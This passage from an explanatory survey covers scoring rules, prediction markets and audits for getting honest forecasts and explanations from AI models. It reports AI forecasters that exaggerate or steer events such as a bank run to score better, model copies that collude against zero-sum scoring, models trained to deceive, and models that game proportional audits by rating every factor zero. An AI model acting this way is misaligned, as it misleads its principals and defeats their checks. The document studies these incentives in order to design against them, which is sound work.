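profit = score of the new price − score of the old price.

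The trader can't change the score of the old price, so under a proper scoring rule it expects to earn most by moving the price to its belief. With the log score, the profit is *b* ln(*new*/*old*), where *new* and *old* are the probabilities of the actual outcome under the new and old prices, and *b* scales the stakes. Suppose *b* is $100, the price is 50% and a trader believes 70%. Moving the price to 70% earns $34 if the event happens and loses $51 if it does not, for an expected profit of about $8. If the trader moved it to 90% instead, it would expect to lose about $7.

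*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) points out that each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score. The market's sponsor therefore pays only for the final forecast. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, or $69 in this example.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which has AI agents trade in such a market, notes that the rule assumes traders are neutral toward risk and consider only the current round. A trader who expects to trade again may gain by first moving the price the wrong way, letting others follow, and then correcting it. The rule also assumes that traders cannot cause the event themselves.

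### Why profit is a poor measure of accuracy

Trading profits depend on how much a model bets as well as on how well it forecasts. Suppose two models buy contracts that cost 50 cents and pay $1 if an event happens, and both correctly forecast a 60% chance that each will pay out. One stakes 5% of its money on each bet and the other stakes 50%. After winning 30 of 50 bets, the first has gained 55% and the second has lost 82%. Profits also depend on timing, since a trader who buys at 50 cents and sells at 60 makes money even if the event never happens.

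*Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six leading models real money to trade on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket for 57 days from January 12, 2026. They lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi, with an average of 22.6%, but an average of 1.1% on Polymarket. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of markets and the way the models traded, since it seems unlikely that they forecast so much better on Polymarket. The paper found that the accuracy of a model's first prediction mattered most for its results, followed by how much it bet when it was right. One model won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket, but this figure is hard to interpret without the prices it paid, since a trader who buys at 90 cents has to win 90% of the time to break even.

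*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes a benchmark without trading. AI agents forecast Polymarket questions and submit encrypted probabilities, which they reveal only after the deadline so that nobody can copy them. An agent's Alpha Score is the Brier score of the market price at the deadline minus the agent's own Brier score. If the price is 60%, the agent reports 80% and the event happens, the Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12. An agent that copies the market always gets 0. The rule is proper because an agent's report cannot affect the market's score.

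Even with this cleaner measure, detecting skill takes many forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent with a true advantage of 0.02 needs about 350 forecasts to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant lead over the market. An advantage of 0.01 requires about 1,400. They assume that the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points. At that distance, an agent whose probabilities were exactly right would have an advantage of 0.0225, so 350 forecasts are enough only for a very good agent. The paper's leaderboard is simulated and uses the names of real models as placeholders, so it doesn't show how well those models forecast. On a live leaderboard, developers who cared more about rank than their average score would again have a reason to exaggerate.

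### When traders share the same mistakes

Markets and averages work well partly because different forecasters make different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested what happens when the traders are copies of one model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on questions with one true and one false answer, in a market that used Hanson's rule with the log score. The correlation between any two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If *N* forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

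*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters, which is only 1.4 for these ten copies. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Markets with up to 40 copies did no better.

Much of the correlation seems to come from preference training, which teaches a model to favor answers that raters prefer. This training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small Tulu 3 model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. But it also raised the large model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a principal may still prefer the more accurate model. Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

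The test questions were about common misconceptions, so the models may have made the same mistakes more often than they would on questions about future events. The researchers also fixed the models' trading rule, so the results concern shared errors, not how models respond to profit.

Shared beliefs can also make forecasts in a contest less honest. Ten bots built on the same model may agree on nearly every question, as in the example at the start of this section, while ten people rarely do. The bots' total scores then stay close together, so a single exaggerated forecast can decide the winner even in a long contest.

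## Forecasts that change the event they predict

A forecast is performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event. If a widely trusted AI says that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely. A forecast of rising infections can have the opposite effect, because the government may act in time to prevent the rise. The proof in section 2 assumed that forecasts have no such effects. The forecasters in this section receive a score for accuracy, either as a reward in training or as money. They care about decisions only because decisions affect their scores, unlike the agents in section 5 that wanted approval for its own sake.

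A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it gives the event exactly the forecast probability. Some events have several self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose an AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Publishing 50% leads some depositors to withdraw and makes the chance of a run 50%, while publishing 90% leads many more to withdraw and makes the chance 90%. Both forecasts are honest, because each would match the AI's own estimate after publication. But the expected Brier loss of an honest forecast *q* is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. The AI therefore gets a better expected score by announcing 90% and making the run more likely. The log and spherical scores create the same incentive, because an honest forecaster's expected score under each is lowest at 50%.

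### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely self-fulfilling

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a forecaster can usually do even better with a number that is not self-fulfilling. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecaster announces 70%, and each point added to the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point.

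| Forecast | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| 75% | 71.25% | 0.2063 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.2050 |
| 85% | 73.75% | 0.2063 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.2100 |

The only self-fulfilling forecast is 70%, but 80% has the lowest expected loss. A small exaggeration makes the event more predictable, which lowers the expected loss in proportion to the exaggeration. The added loss from inaccuracy grows only with the square of the exaggeration, so it is smaller when the exaggeration is small. Some exaggeration therefore lowers the expected loss unless the self-fulfilling forecast is 50%, where a small shift does not make the event more predictable.

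Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when there is only one self-fulfilling forecast. They also prove that if people's reactions to forecasts vary smoothly and randomly from case to case, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a self-fulfilling one between 0% and 100%.

Their own bank-run example has three self-fulfilling forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. If the AI announces *p*, the chance of a run is

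*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

By this formula, the AI gets its best expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement makes the chance of a run 94.6%, and the expected loss is 0.054. The best reassuring forecast is about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078. An AI that maximized its expected score would therefore make a run very likely, although it could have honestly announced 10%.

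### How inaccurate the forecast can be

Under the Brier score, if each one-point change in the forecast moves the event's probability by at most *L* points, the best-scoring forecast differs from the actual probability by at most *L* times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the table, *L* is 0.25 and the best-scoring forecast is 30 points from 50%, so the limit is 7.5 points, which equals the error. A reader who sees a forecast of 80% and knows that *L* is at most 0.25 can conclude that the actual probability is between 72.5% and 87.5%.

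For other proper rules, the limit is *L* times the slope of the curve *F* from section 2, divided by the curve's curvature. The slope measures how much the forecaster gains from making the event more likely, and the curvature determines how much the forecaster loses by misreporting slightly. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no events, a designer can make this limit as small as they want by using an exponential curve.

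The resulting rule would be hard to use. If *L* is 0.25 and the designer wants an error of at most one percentage point, an exponential curve must penalize small misreports about 270,000 times as heavily at 75% as at 25%. A model trained with it might learn almost nothing about the probabilities where penalties are light. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee is similarly uneven. The rule would still favor some self-fulfilling forecasts over others. In the bank example, a rising exponential curve would lead the AI to announce about 90%, and a falling one about 10%, so the designer would need to know which outcome is better.

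With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In the researchers' simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 0.100 across 948 random situations. In many of these situations, the forecast had considerable influence on the outcome, so the errors could be smaller in practice.

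### Would a model trained on past events steer?

One objection to applying this theory to AI is that systems such as *AlphaBet* learn from events that are already over, so their training forecasts cannot affect the outcomes. Even if a developer trains a model on live events, the training algorithm can treat each outcome as fixed and move the forecast toward it.

Oesterheld and colleagues agree that such training gives a model no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast over another. Under suitable conditions, the model settles on one of them, depending on where it starts. In their bank example, a forecast of a 50% chance of a bank run leads to runs 47.6% of the time. A model that starts there and keeps adjusting its forecast to match what it sees will drift down to 10%. A model that starts at 70% will drift up to 90% and do a lot of harm, though only by accident.

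Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, replies that a model could still come to steer events in four ways:

- The model may search for the forecast with the highest expected score, either because its developers built it to do so or because it learned to.
- Developers or customers may keep the versions with the best records, which can favor versions that make events more predictable.
- A model trained only on past events may carry over the aim of a high score to situations where its forecasts have influence.
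- Developers may one day build powerful models without gradient-based training, the method of small weight adjustments that the objection assumes.

Hudson does not estimate how likely these possibilities are. The second seems the easiest to imagine with current models, since it doesn't require them to plan. But it would matter only for forecasts influential enough to change a version's record noticeably.

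### Forecasts for each possible action

Sometimes no forecast is self-fulfilling. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no forecast can be accurate. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected Brier score. The patient then gets no extra care, and the expected loss is 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a forecast just above 70%.

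The hospital could instead ask for a conditional forecast, which gives a probability for each action. The correct answer is then 90% without extra care and 20% with it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Announcing the forecast then doesn't change the probability for each action, so a correct forecast exists.

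But the hospital only sees the outcome of the action it takes, which gives the forecaster a new way to steer the decision. Othman and Sandholm described the problem in 2010. Suppose action A has a 50% chance of success, action B has a 25% chance, and the decision-maker chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B, the decision-maker chooses B, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The false forecast for A is never tested because A is never taken. In the hospital example, the forecaster would claim that extra care raises the risk above 90% so that the hospital withholds it, because deaths without extra care are easier to predict.

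Othman and Sandholm proved that a principal who always takes the action that looks best cannot solve this problem by scoring a single forecaster with a rule that depends on the probabilities and not on whether the outcome is good or bad.

The same problem affects decision markets, which run a separate prediction market for each action and cancel the trades on actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the trader lowers the solar price to 1/3, the company will choose wind and cancel the solar trades, so the trader will earn nothing. By also claiming that wind has no chance, the trader can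 make the company choose solar and expect to earn 2/9 under the paper's quadratic rule.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that every action must have some chance of being chosen for honesty to be the only best strategy in a decision market. The company then divides the score by the probability of the action it took. Suppose it chooses wind with a probability of 95% and solar with a probability of 5%. It multiplies scores for wind by about 1.05 and scores for solar by 20. The trader's expected total is then the same as if the company could see both outcomes, so the trader gains nothing by changing the company's decision. In the example, an honest trader expects to earn 2/9. Claiming that wind has no chance would lower this by 0.32, to an expected loss of about 0.10.

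The paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and gives more weight to questions less likely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

The company can choose the best action almost every time, but it has to take the worst one occasionally. Hudson doubts that people could commit to taking the worst action if it were bad enough. The company also has to multiply an action's score by more when the action is less likely, so if it chose solar one time in a thousand, it would multiply solar's score by 1,000. A developer would need a great deal of training data to include enough of these rare choices.

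### Paying with a share of the result

A principal who doesn't want to randomize can pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action that the principal always takes. They prove that the payment can give the expert a positive reason to be honest only about which action is best and how valuable its result will be on average. If the payment also rewarded the expert for predicting other details, such as how much the results vary, the expert would favor predictable actions. For example, suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome. Under a quadratic accuracy score, an honest forecast would earn 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

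The payments that work are equivalent to selling the expert shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose a share pays 1 if the chosen energy project makes a profit and 0 if it does not, and an expert can buy *m* shares, where *m* can be a fraction, for *m*²/2. The price per share of buying slightly more equals the number of shares the expert already holds, so an expert who recommends wind and believes it has a 40% chance of making a profit will buy 0.4 shares. The expected gain is 0.08, compared with about 0.06 for recommending solar, which has a 1/3 chance. The expert therefore recommends wind, and the number of shares they buy reveals their 40% estimate.

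Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, the principal should not let them sell shares short. An expert who had done so would profit if the project did badly, and so would benefit from giving bad advice.

Boeken and colleagues show that the principal can obtain a full forecast for the chosen action by adding a small accuracy score, provided the principal knows that the values of any two actions differ by at least some margin. An accuracy score that never exceeds that margin cannot make up for recommending a worse action. With wind at 40% and solar at 33%, an accuracy score worth at most 0.06 would be small enough. But all of these payments require the principal to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson points out is often difficult.

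### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues also propose a method that does not require the principal to value the outcomes. A forecaster that steers toward predictable events does so to reduce the second part of the expected Brier loss from section 2, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). If the principal can observe several outcomes under the same forecast and action, it can estimate this part and subtract it. For *n* outcomes, of which a share *s* are yes, the loss becomes

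(*p* − *s*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The expected loss equals (*p* − *q*)², even with only two outcomes. In the example that opened this section, it would be zero for a forecast of either 50% or 90%, so the AI would gain nothing by making a run more likely.

The method suits a hospital with many similar patients much better than it suits a single bank. It gives the forecaster no particular reason to be accurate about actions the principal never takes, although the forecaster gains nothing by lying about them.

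### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and paying each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the principal toward a more predictable action, everyone's score improves, so the gain cancels out. For each action, the principal considers only the most favorable forecast, then takes the action that looks best.

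The table applies this to the earlier example, in which action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance. Both forecasters are honest about B, and the payment is based on the Brier score.

| First forecaster's report for A | Second forecaster's report for A | Action taken | Expected payment to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 |
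| 50% | 20% | A | +0.09 |

If only one forecaster lies, the principal uses the honest forecast and the liar loses. If both lie, the principal chooses B, but either forecaster could earn 0.09 by telling the truth. A forecaster that exaggerated B's chances, for example by claiming 90%, would get B chosen and then lose to its honest rival.

Hudson proves that if all forecasters have the same information, the principal takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every forecast for that action is honest. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. Hudson concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them deliberately.

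The method can also handle a very large number of actions. The principal can split them in half, ask about each half, keep the better half and repeat. With 1,000 actions, this takes about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. The simulated principal chose at random but was more likely to pick actions with better predicted outcomes. The training algorithm was designed to account for each forecast's effect on that choice. Networks trained with an ordinary score learned to influence the principal's choice. They became the most accurate about whichever action the principal took, but their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an early rise. With zero-sum training, accuracy improved on both measures, and the principal's results improved for longer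 and reached a higher level.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Hudson then trained one group with the principal's choice held fixed, as in training on past data, and another with zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same network. The zero-sum training reduced steering faster and further, but when the two forecasts were identical, it gave about the same results as holding the choice fixed. These results suggest that ordinary training on past data may not fully remove steering. But the networks learned to steer only because the training algorithm rewarded it, so the experiments don't show how often language models would learn to do so.

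### Collusion and private information

The scheme is vulnerable if the forecasters collude. Their payments always add up to zero, so they can't all gain by lying together, but they don't lose anything either, as the third row of the table shows. The principal relies on one of them to abandon the joint lie for the extra 0.09. Two copies of the same model may reason the same way and never do so. If they had even a slight outside reason to prefer action B, the score would not deter them from lying.

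Cooperation among forecasters can also help the principal. If the principal averages the forecasts of three or more forecasters instead of using the most favorable one, they may all understate how good the best action is, and none can correct the average alone. Hudson (2024) proves, in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, that this problem disappears if forecasters can change their reports in groups. All but one can then correct the average together and profit at the expense of the one left out.

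The proofs also assume that the forecasters know the same things. Suppose one forecaster knows that solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit, the other believes 2/3, and both give wind 2/5. A principal who uses the most favorable forecast will choose solar, which is the worse option. The better-informed forecaster benefits, because it beats its rival only if the principal chooses solar. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work.

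### Reporting a set of values

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) accepts that forecasts influence events and tries to stop the forecaster from choosing among self-fulfilling answers. In the paper's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all be self-fulfilling, because the investors' reaction to any of them would make it accurate. If the forecaster picks one, it is in effect deciding the startup's chance of success.

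Heitzig suggests that the forecaster report a set of probabilities instead. A reader may act on the whole set, on any part of it, or as if the forecaster had reported nothing. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from these reactions. The forecaster reports the smallest such set, so the rule determines which set to report.

The result is easiest to understand when a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success and the reaction to a range lies between the reactions to the individual numbers in it. If the forecaster may report only intervals, the answer then runs from the chance of success without a forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated updating would reach. Suppose the startup has a 40% chance of success if the founder gets no forecast. Announcing 40% lowers the chance to 31%, announcing 31% lowers it further, and the process ends at 10%,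 where the forecast is self-fulfilling. The answer is therefore 10% to 40%.

The paper's full example does not meet the second condition, because uncertainty unsettles the founder. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set is then everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. Heitzig also considers a version that must include every self-fulfilling forecast. The resulting range, 10% to 90%, treats all of those forecasts equally but gives the founder very little information.

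A simpler way to avoid the problem is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Heitzig objects that the answer describes the wrong situation, since the founder will have read the forecast.

The set-based approach requires a model that predicts how people would react to every possible answer, including those it never gives. The developers can check only its prediction for the answer they publish. The model could therefore influence events by giving false predictions about the reactions to other answers, which could change the set the rule selects. Heitzig's design tries to prevent this by training the model only for accuracy, with no reward that depends on which answer the rule selects. The paper leaves open how to estimate the unobserved reactions.

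### Audits and harmful actions

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers whether audits could deter manipulation. An audit here means investigating whether the forecaster misreported, for example by demanding a bank's internal documents, and not just checking the outcome. Chan assumes that audits are more likely to discover larger misreports, so the expected penalty grows with the square of the misreport.

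In the first table of this section, the best forecast without audits was 80%, although the self-fulfilling forecast was 70%. If the expected penalty for a misreport of size *d* is *kd*²/2, Chan's formula gives a best forecast of 70% plus 10/(1 + *k*) percentage points. This is 72% when *k* is 4 and 71% when *k* is 9. Larger penalties bring the best forecast closer to 70%, but no finite penalty makes it exactly 70%. Chan proves that the same is true of every strictly proper scoring rule, unless the honest forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%.

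Dropping the accuracy score solves this problem. If the forecaster receives a fixed payment minus the expected audit penalty, it gains nothing by making the event more predictable, and its best report is the honest one. But the auditor has to recognize a misreport, which is hard when a false forecast looks as plausible as an honest one. Chan also points out that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm, though a developer could subtract it from a training reward.

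Some forecasters can also change an event by acting on it directly. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) point out that a company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully may reward sabotage. If the payment is 1 minus the Brier score, an employee who believes the launch has a 50% chance of success expects to earn 0.75. The employee would earn 1 by making sure the launch fails and forecasting 0%.

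Payment in shares removes the incentive to sabotage the launch. If each share pays 1 for a successful launch, and the employee can buy *m* shares for *m*²/2, an honest forecast of 50% has an expected gain of 0.125, while sabotage reduces the gain to zero. Shi and colleagues find that payment rules that never reward actions against the principal's interests can be expensive. In the worst case, their cost relative to an ordinary rule grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

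## Payment when outcomes are rarely or never checked

A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, but finding out the outcome can be expensive, and for some questions it is impossible. When checking is expensive, a principal can check a few reports at random. A principal can also pay forecasters by comparing their reports with one another, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. The payments in this section can be money or training rewards, and the experiments that train a model use rewards.

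### Paying for a random sample of reports

Suppose an insurer asks a model for the chance that each of 10,000 claims is fraudulent, but can afford to investigate only 500. The insurer can wait for all the reports, pick 500 claims at random, pay 20 times the usual score for those reports and pay nothing for the rest. Zhou and colleagues scale their payments in this way in the mechanism from section 5. The payment for a report *p* is

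(*z*/*ε*) × *S*(*p*, *y*),

where *S* is the score, *ε* is the chance of an audit, and *z* is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if not. The average of *z* is *ε*, so the expected payment is the same as if the insurer checked every claim. Under a proper rule, the model still does best to report its belief.

The payments vary much more, though. If the score is 1 minus the Brier score, a model that honestly forecasts 70% earns 0.91 or 0.51 when every claim is checked, with an average of 0.79. If the insurer audits only 5% of claims, the model earns 20 times as much (18.2 or 10.2) when a claim is checked and nothing otherwise. The average is still 0.79, but the standard deviation rises from 0.18 to 3.5. A training algorithm would need about 370 times as many forecasts to measure the average payment equally well.

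Most of this noise comes from whether an audit happens, and the insurer can remove that part. It can pay a fixed 0.79 for every report and, after an audit, add 20 times the difference between the score and 0.79. The fixed amount does not depend on the report, so the incentive is unchanged, but the standard deviation falls to 0.82. The algorithm then needs only 20 times as many forecasts as under ordinary scoring, and no more checks.

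Risk aversion also distorts reports more when payments are large and rare. The forecaster in section 2 that believed 80% and reported 72% would report about 53% if the insurer multiplied its payments by 20. Capping rewards can also weaken the incentive to report honestly. If a developer capped the reward at 10, any report between about 30% and 70% would earn 10 after an audit, whether or not the claim was fraudulent.

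The principal must also carry out the audits it promised. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), an economic model of regulation, notes that a regulator who expects every report to be truthful has no reason to pay for an audit afterwards. If the forecaster foresees this, the threat of an audit has no effect. The regulator therefore needs to bind itself to a fixed rate of audits.

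### Why the report must not affect the chance of an audit

Checking claims more often when they report higher probabilities can reward dishonesty if the principal does not adjust the payment for the chance of an audit. Suppose the chance of an audit equals the reported probability and the model believes 70%. If the principal charges the Brier score as a fine after each audit, an honest report has an expected fine of 0.7 × 0.21, or 0.147. A report of 0% is never audited and therefore never fined, so the model does best to report 0%. If the principal instead pays 1 minus the Brier score after each audit, an honest report earns 0.553 on average and a report of 100% earns 0.70, so the model does best to report 100%.

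If the chance of an audit depends on the report, the principal could correct for this by dividing each payment by that chance. This works only if every report has some chance of an audit, and it makes payments very large for reports that are rarely audited. Choosing what to audit without looking at the reports is simpler.

Making the chance of an audit depend on the report can deter lying when an audit directly reveals a lie. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026), agents report their competence to a principal who can test it. Everyone who claims less than a certain level gets the same fixed payment without a test, and above that level the chance of a test rises with the claim. Suppose the fixed payment is 0.5, an untested claim of 0.8 earns 0.8, and a detected liar forfeits the payment and is fined 1. Testing one in six claims of 0.8 is then enough to remove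 the gain from lying. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) similarly sets a separate audit chance for each possible report and penalizes detected misreports. A probability forecast is different, because a single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster who said 80% believed 60%.

### Audits of a model's explanations

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (October 2026) studies what happens when audits follow the report. It concerns models' explanations of their decisions rather than forecasts of events. The model answers a question, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input influenced its answer. In a question about hiring, for example, the parts include the candidates' identity, their behavior and the requirements of the job. To check a rating, the researchers change that part of the input three times and score the rating by its squared distance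 from the fraction of those changes that altered the answer.

The check is noisy because it uses only three changes. If a part affects the answer half the time, even an honest rating of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.083 when audited. When the chance of an audit is proportional to the rating, a rating of 0 is never audited and loses nothing, so the model can avoid every loss by claiming that nothing influenced its answer.

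The first test of this used a program that always chose the best-paying report. With audits proportional to the ratings, it falsely reported zero for 36.9% of factors across 4,000 records, and for 39.7% in a subsample of 600. When audits did not depend on the ratings, it was always truthful. The 63.1% of factors that it rated correctly in the full set appear to be those with no influence, for which zero was the right answer. If so, it reported zero for practically every factor that did have influence. When the program received a bonus for each audited factor it rated as important, it instead inflated 63.1% of factors, apparently the ones with no influence.

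The proposed fix reserves part of the audit budget for checks that ignore the ratings. With 10% reserved, the program was truthful in 98.4% of cases in the subsample, but that share may be too small elsewhere. By the study's formula, if every factor changed the answer half the time, honesty would beat reporting all zeros only with a reserve above 25%. For forecasts of single events that each have a 70% chance of happening, the same calculation gives a threshold of 30%.

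The researchers then gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports, including the truthful one and one that rated everything zero. When the menu listed each report's expected reward, the models almost always chose the all-zero report under proportional audits and the truthful report under independent ones. This is weak evidence of strategic skill, since the prompt instructed them to pick the highest reward shown. Without the listed rewards, they adapted much less to the type of audit, even though the prompt stated that factors rated 0 would essentially never be audited. In repeated games with feedback on their total reward, the two strongest models hid more under proportional audits, and the difference appeared early in the 20 rounds. A training algorithm would give similar feedback many thousands of times, so a developer should not assume that a model will fail to find the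 loophole.

### Why paying for agreement fails

If nobody can check any outcomes, the principal can use peer prediction, which pays a forecaster by comparing its report with other forecasters' reports. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) explains the method with the example of Alice, who reviews a plumber. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%. Before the job, Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that her plumber is good, so she expects him to satisfy 75% of customers. She raises this estimate to 87% if he does good work for her and lowers it to 39% if he does bad work.

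The simplest rule would pay Alice $1 whenever her review matches another customer's. This works here because an unhappy Alice expects the other customer to be unhappy too. But suppose she had initially been 95% sure that the plumber was good. Even after bad work, she would still think another customer had a 67% chance of being satisfied, so she would expect to earn more by writing a positive review.

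Jurca and Faltings correct this by paying more for agreement on the rarer answer. In the original example, Alice earns $1.54 if she and the other customer both leave good reviews, and $2.62 if both leave bad ones. If the other customer is honest, Alice then expects to earn exactly $1 more by telling the truth than by lying, whatever her experience.

Honesty is now an equilibrium, but so is everyone writing the same review. Customers earn $2.62 each if they all always write bad reviews and $1.54 if they all always write good ones, compared with an average of about $1.40 if they are honest. Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each review with at least four others and paying most when all but one agree. Customers who all write the same review would then never earn the top payment, but honest customers often would, because real services sometimes fail.

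### Paying for help in predicting another answer

A different solution is to pay for information instead of agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt an existing rule of this kind to language models. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely the target answer is before and after it reads the source answer. The source earns

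log Pr(target answer | source answer) − log Pr(target answer).

If reading the source raises the expert's probability for the target from 30% to 60%, the source earns ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 15%, the source loses 0.69. Each model serves as both source and target, and its score is the average of what it earns as a source.

This is the log score with another model's answer in place of the outcome. If the expert knows the figures in the plumber example and the other customer is honest, Alice's expected payments are as follows.

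| Alice's experience | Honest review | False review |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | +0.04 | −0.45 |
| Bad work | +0.29 | −0.34 |

If everyone always writes the same review, the expert already knows what the target will say, and everyone earns 0. Honest customers earn about 0.11 on average, so customers no longer gain by agreeing on a fixed answer.

Qiu and colleagues state two theorems. The first says that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any participant more. It assumes that all the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. The second allows their starting beliefs to differ, provided they come from a common population and the differences are limited. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. The required number of each is

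(16*K*/*ε*) × ln(*K*/*ε* + *A*/*δ*),

where *K* measures how much beliefs can vary, *ε* is the largest gain from lying that the designer accepts, *A* is the number of possible answers, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. With *K* at 2, *ε* at 0.1, four possible answers and *δ* at 5%, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many experts. The condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary, but the experiments used much smaller groups, so the theorem does not guarantee their results.

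### Experiments with peer prediction

To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then used the method to score answers to questions drawn from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The participants were four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. They trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each, which restored most of the accuracy it had lost. Having a 7-billion-parameter language model judge the answers directly worked less well.

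A separate test measured how often an honest copy of a model scored higher than a copy told to deceive. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, where 50% is chance. With a small expert of 360 million parameters, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B scored higher on 80% of questions. When Qwen2.5-3B was the expert and the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%.

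Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer itself, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, which makes an honest source more valuable and a deceptive one more harmful. The method's performance also varied by subject. Scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across mathematics topics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, scores correlated negatively with the correctness of individual answers, whereas a direct judge of that size gave a positive correlation of 0.24. A developer who already has a capable and trustworthy judge would do better to use that judge than this method.

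The results also depended on how many participants lied. With Mistral-7B as the expert, the honest models scored higher when one of the four participants lied, but the liars scored higher when two or three did. A smaller expert resisted deception better. With it, the honest models still scored higher when two of the four lied, but the results were mixed when three did. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover collusion.

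### Replacing the outcome with a better-informed forecaster

Probability forecasts allow a more direct substitute for the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score each forecaster against a later one who has more information. If the forecast is *p* and the later forecast is *r*, the payment is

*r* ln *p* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*).

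A forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely doesn't know what the later forecaster will report, but should expect that report, *r*, to average 70%. For example, it might expect 90% with probability two-thirds and 30% with probability one-third. Its expected payment depends on *r* only through this average, so its best report is 70%. In the full design, the market stops at random after some report, and the final forecast determines the payment of all but a few participants.

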